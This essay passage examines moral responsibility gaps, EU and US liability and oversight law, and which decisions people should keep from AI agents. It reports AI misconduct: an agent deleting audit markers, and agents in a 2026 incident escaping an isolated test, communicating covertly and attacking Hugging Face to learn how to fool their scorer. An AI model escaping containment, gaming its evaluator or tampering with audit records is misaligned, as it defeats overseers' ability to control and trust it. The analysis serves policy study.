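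Legislators could instead forbid particular steps, such as a model setting the tests that its successor must pass or changing the records that auditors use to check it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent broke a rule of that kind when it deleted its markers, and the researchers could prove it from the log. Such a rule would be cheaper for a company to follow than a general ban, and an inspector could check compliance without deciding how much of the research the AI had led.

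## Moral responsibility when no person made the decision

Suppose the water utility's agents install the software that leaves drinking water standing for four days, and forty people fall ill. The agents wrote the code, proved it met the specification and classed it as a minor revision, so the engineer never saw it. The people who fell ill will want to know who is to blame, but there may be nobody to blame.

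Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the way people ordinarily divide blame for machines. A manufacturer tells the owner what a machine will do, and the owner accepts responsibility for using it that way. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, its owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no owner expects that. Matthias argued that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

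1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict or control what it does.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. Some harms therefore have no one to answer for them.

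One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes. He thought that society could not do without such machines and would have to change its morals and laws to deal with the gap.

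In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose targets unpredictably, the commanding officer didn't choose this target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer.

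### Four kinds of gap

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four things that can go missing, and all four could be missing at the utility:

- *Culpability*: nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the illness.
- *Moral accountability*: people can't explain their actions to one another. The engineer can't tell a sick customer why the pumps ran as they did.
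- *Public accountability*: a public body can't explain itself to citizens. The board can't answer the city council's questions, because the AI company keeps the details of its model secret.
- *Active responsibility*: people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out. Nobody at the utility thought that checking the chlorine was part of their job.

A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the others. A compensation fund would pay the people who fell ill without explaining anything to them. A full analysis of the code, published six months later, would let the board answer the council, but it would come too late to help anyone prevent the illness.

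### Answering for the decision to deploy

Matthias's critics accept that nobody can predict everything a learning machine does, but point out that somebody chose to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can deserve blame if it kills civilians. People already think this way about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but could have chosen not to drink.

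The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this reasoning. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) notes that no person directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

Matthias allowed that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without warning of its dangers. He did not think statistics could settle who was to blame, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. For many harms, though, statistics are enough. Suppose one revision in 10,000 makes the utility's water unsafe in a way that the specification doesn't cover. The managers can't tell which one it will be. But the agents install about 14,600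 revisions a year, so the chance of at least one unsafe revision is

1 − 0.9999^14,600 ≈ 77%

Managers who knew this and bought no chlorine sensors would deserve blame for the illness, even though they could not have foreseen which revision would cause it. If the rate were one in ten million, the yearly chance would be about 0.15%, and installing the software might have been reasonable. If people fell ill anyway, there would still be a gap in responsibility.

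The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think that people can tolerate such gaps in responsibility. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, but for AI its meaning is in dispute. If technical experts alone decide, the people who might deserve blame will set the standard for it. Courts have already become less willing to let doctors' opinions alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

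### Blaming a group

Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is. The philosopher Philip Pettit has defended this view with cases in which a group reaches a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose the utility's three directors agree to install the agents only if the answers to three questions are all yes.

| | Are the tests good enough? | Would the manual backup work? | Do the savings justify the risk? | Would this director install the agents? |
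|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately, it installs the agents even though every director thinks it shouldn't. Blaming any one director for the board's decision seems unfair, but the board could have chosen a better procedure.

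Group responsibility gives the public an organisation that can explain itself, pay compensation and change its rules. It may not satisfy people who want to see a person punished. Long before AI, large organisations also caused harm for which no one person was clearly to blame, because each employee contributed a little and none saw the whole. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

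### Does a gap matter?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and Peter Königs, also a philosopher, questions whether such a gap would be so bad. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) associates Tigard with a forward-looking responsibility for putting things right, and Königs with the view that existing institutions can cope. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that one would not necessarily be a problem if they did.

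If the agents cut the number of people who fell ill each year from fifty to five, most residents would accept that nobody was to blame for the five. But the number might rise again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to be careful. They also worry about compensation and about the public's wish to find a scapegoat. Insurance could address only the first of these concerns.

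### When an AI designed the system that failed

If a person had written the reservoir schedule, investigators could ask whether she had thought about chlorine, and could compare her work with that of a competent water engineer. The agents can produce an explanation too, but it may not describe what led them to the schedule.

Matthias anticipated part of this difficulty. He observed that genetic programming, which improves programs by variation and selection much as AlphaEvolve does, puts machine-written code between the programmer and the product. But in genetic programming a person still set up the process and decided what counted as success. The utility's agents also choose many of their own tests, and their software determines which revisions the engineer sees.

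An investigator would therefore have to find out who made earlier decisions, such as leaving water quality out of the goal and letting the agents classify their own revisions. In the chlorine case, this would probably be enough to assign blame. Any water chemist knows that chlorine decays, so the managers' failure to ask one was ordinary negligence. At the other extreme, the software might set off a chemical reaction in old pipes that no scientist had described. Nobody would be to blame for that, just as nobody would be if a person had designed the software.

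AI design creates a new gap in responsibility in cases between these two. Suppose the managers did include a chlorine limit, and the agents applied it correctly in thousands of revisions but misapplied it in one, an error a competent engineer would have avoided. A human designer who made that error would have been negligent, but an AI can make it without anybody having been careless, if the managers tested the agents properly and had good reason to rely on them. As agents become more reliable, such errors should become rarer, but it will also be harder to blame anyone for trusting the agents.

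### The moral crumple zone

In practice, somebody often takes the blame anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, the human operator in Elish's comparison absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

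On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside marked crosswalks. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her.

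Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that some moral blame also belongs to Uber, for testing unfinished technology on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies.

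Vasquez was partly to blame, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. But Uber had left her alone to do a kind of monitoring that people do badly, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

The utility's engineer would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone if the faulty revision had gone to her for approval. The log would record her approval, but not that she had no way of understanding the revision. An organisation that gives someone a duty without the means to carry it out can thus both create a responsibility gap and hide it.

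### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments have supported "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define it by two conditions. They don't think having a human in the loop is sufficient, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

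*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change to suit them if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It gave the right answers on its usual photographs, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

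*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The utility fails the tracking condition. Its agents respond to pressure and electricity prices, so they would carry on as before if standing water became dangerous. The utility fails the condition even in months when the water happens to be safe. Adding chlorine sensors and a limit would correct the failure for that one danger. More autonomy can also improve tracking. An agent that read customers' complaints about the taste and adjusted the flow would respond to more of people's reasons than the old fixed controllers did.

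The utility also fails the tracing condition, because the necessary knowledge is scattered. The engineer knows the pipes, the AI company knows the model's weaknesses, and the managers who chose to use the agents know little about either. The utility could train one manager in the agents' known failures, give her the power to stop the agents, and have her accept responsibility before they start work. She would need to know when not to trust the code, even without understanding it, and forty revisions a day could soon make that knowledge outdated.

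These conditions help identify what a system lacks, but they don't settle how much knowledge is enough or whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about the relevant reasons, and that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with such control. At the utility, compatibility would depend on whether the limits stayed fixed while the code changed.

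### A theorem about accountability

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga published what they describe as a proof that, above a certain level of AI autonomy, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility. Their theorem applies when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. At the utility, for example, an agent writes a revision, a monitor comments on it, the engineer approves or refuses it, and the agent takes her decision into account when writing the next revision.

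Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. Its executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy measures how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Multiplying the two gives its compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops. A division of responsibility gives each participant, human or AI, a share of every kind of outcome, and it must meet four requirements:

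1. Only participants who affected the outcome have a share.
2. No participant's share is larger than the probability of that kind of outcome, given what the participant did and knew.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would want and what the agent works out independently. They also assume that participants can foresee an outcome only if they affect it, and the reverse, and that the effects passing around the loop settle into one stable state. From this they argue that, for some outcomes, only members of the loop can have a share and none can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). The total has to be 1, which is impossible when

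Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.72, each member can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, so together they account for at most 84% and at least 16% belongs to nobody. In the paper's examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, both below the threshold.

The second requirement already contains most of the conclusion, and the last step is simple arithmetic. A drunk driver may have less than a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home. If he does kill someone, the requirement limits his share of the responsibility to less than a thousandth. The rest would belong to nobody, although no AI was involved and almost everyone would blame him. The chance of a harm is not the same as a person's share of the blame for it, even if both are numbers between 0 and 1.

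Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. That requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a legal test of causation and don't derive it from their model. The drunk driver's case shows that the total can be far smaller.

Under this threshold, adding a clerk who understands nothing to the loop of three raises the limit from 0.84 to 1.12 and removes the impossibility. This is odd because the problem of many hands suggests that adding people usually makes responsibility harder to assign.

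Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 systems, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicts, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent. They also note that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem therefore adds little to Matthias's argument, but it does make clear that anyone who limits blame to what people could foresee must either limit the autonomy of AI or accept, as Simpson and Müller do, that some harms are nobody's fault.

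### Sanctions that fall around the AI

Blame and punishment also affect what people do before anything goes wrong. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a scientist whose computer simulation keeps failing. She could make it finish by loosening an error check, but she knows her colleagues may find out and her career may suffer. An AI agent with the same task has no career to lose. If it loosens the check, engineers may retrain it or shut it down and a court may fine the company, but those penalties fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this *accountability asymmetry*.

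One could reply that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that regulating its maker is enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that a company's fear of fines has to lead it to limit what the agent can do, and that those limits must be in place before the agent acts. Future AI systems might care about penalties themselves, but he doubts that this would be an improvement, since a system that wanted to keep its authority might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

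The contrast with people is less sharp than it first appears. Developers can penalise shortcuts during training, and the resulting habits influence an agent when it acts, much as a conscience influences a person. DeBardeleben classes this as alignment, which he considers valuable but different from accountability. Deterrence doesn't always work on people either; Vasquez, for example, looked away from the road despite the risk of prison.

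At the utility, the threat of sanctions can still influence the managers, who decide what the agents may change. A manager who knows she will have to answer for unsafe water has a strong reason to pay for chlorine sensors, provided the board names her as responsible before the agents start work and lets her refuse to use the agents. If the board names the engineer instead, the engineer can protect herself only by refusing every revision she doesn't understand, which would be nearly all of them.

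## What the law demands of developers and users

Courts and legislators have to decide who must act and who must pay, whether or not anybody deserves moral blame. A duty to oversee applies before anything goes wrong. A duty to report requires a company to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. Liability determines who compensates the victims. A water utility could meet its duty to oversee by having a well-trained engineer at the stop switch and still owe damages to forty sick customers.

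### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

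| What the overseer must be able to do | The utility's engineer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She sees pressures and alarms, but forty revisions a day make her knowledge outdated |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines | A training course could cover this |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can't follow the code and has only the agents' summary |
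| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She can refuse major revisions, but minor ones take effect without her |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Her switch works, but fixed pump speeds may be unsafe when a main has burst |

The Act divides responsibility for making this possible between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Another article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the AI company would have to give the engineer a usable screen and stop function, and the utility's managers would have to give her training and support. A utility that assembled its own agents from a general-purpose model might also count as the provider, and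 would then have both sets of duties. Either party could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money would not go to people who fell ill.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), but EU governments gave final approval to a delay five weeks before that date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in other products. The same dates apply to the human oversight rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

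The utility would fall under the earlier date, if the rules cover its agents at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. Its preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The utility's pumps can't run without the agents' software, so a lawyer could argue that the agents are not a safety component, even though they could do far more harm than a pressure monitor.

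Other agents may also escape the high-risk rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. It also criticises the Act for treating a system as having clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it goes into service. However, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. The AI company could, for instance, get approval for all revisions that keep the pressure between 2 and 6 bar and the chlorine above a set minimum. That would suit the utility well, but the assessment would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to include.

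### Does Article 14 ask for the impossible?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, criticizes the Act for relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, made a more detailed case earlier in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found two main faults. People can't do most of what the policies require, and promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the staff who use them when things go wrong.

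Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the decision. Most of the policies he studied concerned officials who saw one recommendation at a time, such as a judge reading a risk score. His objection to these policies applies more strongly to an engineer who receives forty software revisions a day.

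Article 14 is open to the same criticism. Its drafters knew about automation bias but addressed it only by requiring that overseers can stay aware of it, and people who know about a bias often still have it. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could arguably insist on proof. The utility could offer the engineer's results on planted faults, but the article doesn't require such a test or set a passing score.

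### Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on what the largest AI developers must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

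New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold as California's law but allows only 72 hours for a report, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. California and New York require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, but don't require them to let an outsider check their compliance.

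The revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that earned $400 million a year could supply agents to a hundred water utilities and still avoid the heaviest duties. The utilities develop no models, so they have no duties under any of the three laws. If a utility's customers fell ill, the utility would report the illnesses under the ordinary rules for drinking water, but the AI company might never have to report anything.

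### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the details of reporting laws matter. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and spent about two and a half days on the attack.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that, by accident, were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked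 so that they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway.

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and could remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR took no payment and found no unexplained redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". It said agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", and that safeguards would have to work at the agents' speed. It also disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise what those messages meant.

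OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were involved, and it said so publicly the next day.

A company that reported this quickly would meet even New York's deadline, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of the incident. The delay came from poor monitoring, which carries no penalty under any of the deadlines, so a developer that monitors its agents badly in effect gets more time to report what they do.

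California law might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a developer's test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the company could argue that this exception applies and the state could argue that it doesn't. Fifteen states asked OpenAI for more information than it had given, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

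### Who pays for the harm

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously.

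AB 316 removes only one defence. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law also doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the utility's customers would still have to prove negligence or find another legal ground for their claim.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because victims don't have to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

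A sick customer could find it impossible to prove a defect in code that nobody understands. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, they can presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for defects that arise after it sells a product, but it is liable if they come from software updates under its control.

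The directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A court might therefore treat the utility as the manufacturer of the pump software its agents wrote, and the AI company as the manufacturer of the agents. If both were liable, a customer could claim the full amount from either, and the two would settle their shares between themselves.

Who would pay depends on what went wrong. The table gives the likely results for three versions of the accident, if no contract or special immunity changes them.

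| What went wrong | California, with AB 316 | EU, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| The managers left water quality out of the agents' goal | The utility, for negligence. The AI company might share the cost if it gave poor warnings | The utility, and also the AI company if people could expect its agents to allow for chlorine |
| The agents misapplied a chlorine limit once, despite careful testing | Possibly nobody. The AI company might pay if a court treated its software as a defective product | The AI company, the utility or both, without proof that anyone was careless |
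| The water reacted with old pipes in a way unknown to science | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, in countries that allow a defence for undiscoverable defects |

The directive makes the most difference when the agents misapply a limit, because the people who fell ill would receive compensation even if nobody was to blame. The engineer is unlikely to pay in any of these cases, since employers are usually liable for their staff's mistakes at work. If the utility is publicly owned, its share of the compensation will come from water bills or taxes, so the victims and their neighbours will pay part of it.

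Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, and damage to their private property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

### What California's suit could settle

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, left out or removed safeguards when testing them, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

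California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the disputed practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has investigated the problem openly and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

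The court may have to decide whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the whole community. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the doctrine to companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid maker. California argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

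The suit could also clarify how specifically a company must be able to foresee a harm. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on that particular company. But Blycha and colleagues argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so an agent's unpredictability is a known risk and doesn't excuse the company. If courts agree, the defence of unforeseeability that AB 316 leaves open will become harder to use with each incident that becomes public. The utility's managers could hardly claim that unsafe water was unforeseeable if agents in another city had already caused it.

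A ruling might also establish when a company's general assurances about safety count as misleading business statements. A strict standard could make companies more honest, or lead them to promise as little as possible. The laws that require published safety frameworks limit how little companies can say.

The suit is a civil case under state law, so it won't settle whether anybody committed a crime. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write that no court has yet decided how to measure intent under the main federal computer-crime law when an AI system breaks in. They suggest that prosecutors could rely on a provision about recklessly causing damage. That provision still requires somebody to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and no employee did, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' access as OpenAI's own. Cohen and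 colleagues point to the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across American computers in 1988 and did damage without further direction from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

The suit would not compensate Hugging Face either. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, but neither demand is a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The suit may also not resolve the questions it raises. The parties could settle, and other courts wouldn't have to follow the trial court's ruling unless a higher court upheld it.

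### Proposals for agents that outpace the people responsible

A court may take years to assign responsibility for something an agent did in a second. Blycha and colleagues propose moving part of the legal process to the moment when the agent acts:

1. An official registry links each agent to an identified person or company.
2. That person or company sets out what the agent may do, in a form that software can check.
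3. Before each action, the software checks the agent's authority and any laws that apply.
4. The person or company can withdraw the authority at any time, which stops further actions.

At the utility, a rule against leaving water in a reservoir for more than two days could block a revision within milliseconds, and a record would show who set it. But many legal duties are hard to turn into code. "Take reasonable care", for example, requires different things on a quiet night and during a fire. Blycha and colleagues list the difficulty of drafting such rules among the limits of their scheme, along with participants who stay outside it. An agent that had escaped from a test would have no reason to consult the registry, though companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

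Strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would be simpler. The deployer would pay for any harm, whether or not it could have foreseen it, and so would have a reason to limit what the agent may do. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may be unable to insure against this risk and may then stop using agents. Suppose 500 utilities each have a 1% chance of a harmful failure in a year. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about five claims a year and will seldom face more than 12. If all 500 use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, the insurer may receive no claims for decades and then 500 at once. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer needs about forty times as much money in reserve. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping operators' liability and covering some of the remaining risk themselves, which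 shifts part of the cost to taxpayers.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea in 2018. An agent with its own funds could pay victims without a trial about which human was at fault, but a company could give its agent very little money and leave the victims with nobody else to sue. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every agent to carry insurance, but they could instead require its owner to carry the insurance, without making the agent a person.

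Other proposals aim to establish the facts faster. METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Companies may object that such access exposes trade secrets, and employees may say less if their answers could end up in court. American aviation law addresses part of this problem by keeping the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

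So far, developers can choose whether to let such investigators in. METR acknowledged that, while writing and editing its report on OpenAI, it was aware that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. That is a good reason to make investigations compulsory after serious incidents, as they are after plane crashes. Legislators would then have to define a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 does, or an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify.

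## Which decisions people should keep

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, but they leave companies largely free to choose which decisions to give to machines. A water utility that expected to compensate customers who got sick from its water might still let AI agents decide everything if that cost less than employing engineers. Few residents would want a say in the speed of one pump, but most would object if the agents chose which part of the city went without water in a drought.

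### Four tests

People who want to reserve a decision for humans usually appeal to one of these features:

- *Irreversibility*: nobody can undo the decision later, except perhaps at great cost.
- *Size of the possible harm*: a bad choice could hurt many people.
- *Contested values*: the choice turns on something that reasonable people disagree about and no measurement could settle.
- *Effect on who decides later*: the decision changes who can make, or correct, the decisions that follow.

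Irreversibility is a good reason for people to keep a decision if a mistake would also be serious. If people kept every irreversible decision, an agent could do almost nothing, because it can't unsend an email or return water to a reservoir. When people can reverse a decision, they can let the agents try it and look at the result, but otherwise they have to judge it beforehand.

The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more it matters that the decision goes to whoever is most likely to get it right, which is sometimes a machine. Nuclear reactors, for example, shut themselves down when instruments detect certain dangerous conditions, because the operators might be too slow.

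People have a stronger claim to make decisions that involve contested values, though they can make them in advance. A council can decide in March which customers will lose water first in an August shortage, and AI agents can then apply its list.

 

The strongest reason for people to keep a decision is that it affects who decides later, because keeping such decisions protects their means of correcting every other mistake. A city that wrongly lets the agents set pump speeds can take that power back, but it may be unable to if it has also let them decide who may take power back. Almost any decision shifts influence a little, so the test should cover only changes to permissions, approval rules, monitors and the means of stopping the agents.

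### A shut-off, a strike and a successor

| | Emergency shut-off at the utility | Strike by an autonomous weapon | Approval of a more capable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Mostly, by reopening the valve | Not for anyone it kills | Only until somebody copies the model or it helps to build others |
| How large is the possible harm? | A district without water, possibly some deaths | A few deaths, or a war | Possibly very large, and hard to estimate |
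| Which values are in dispute? | Who should lose water first | How many civilian deaths a military aim can justify | How much risk to accept, and for whose benefit |
| Does it change who decides later? | Hardly | It can commit a country to fighting | Yes, because the model may help to design and test its successors |

Suppose a water main bursts and loses 500 litres a second. If agents close the valves in 20 seconds, 10 cubic metres escape. An engineer might need 12 minutes, by which time 360 cubic metres would have escaped, enough to fill an underpass 30 metres long and 6 metres wide to a depth of 2 metres. So the agents should close the valves, but people should decide in advance which customers have priority, and only people should be able to disable the shut-off.

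All four tests favour keeping the decision to strike with people, but here too a person may not have enough time to decide. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1970s. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. The crew can still decide when to switch the gun on, and its usual target is a machine. But it could also fire at an airliner, so the crew has to consider who else is nearby before switching it on.

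Approving a new model is the easiest of the three decisions to reserve for people, because weeks of review are a short delay compared with the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) The company has also proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't set the threshold or explain how to pass. If a company's own staff settle these contested points, people will have kept the decision, but most of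 those exposed to the risk will have had no say.

### When the machine decides better

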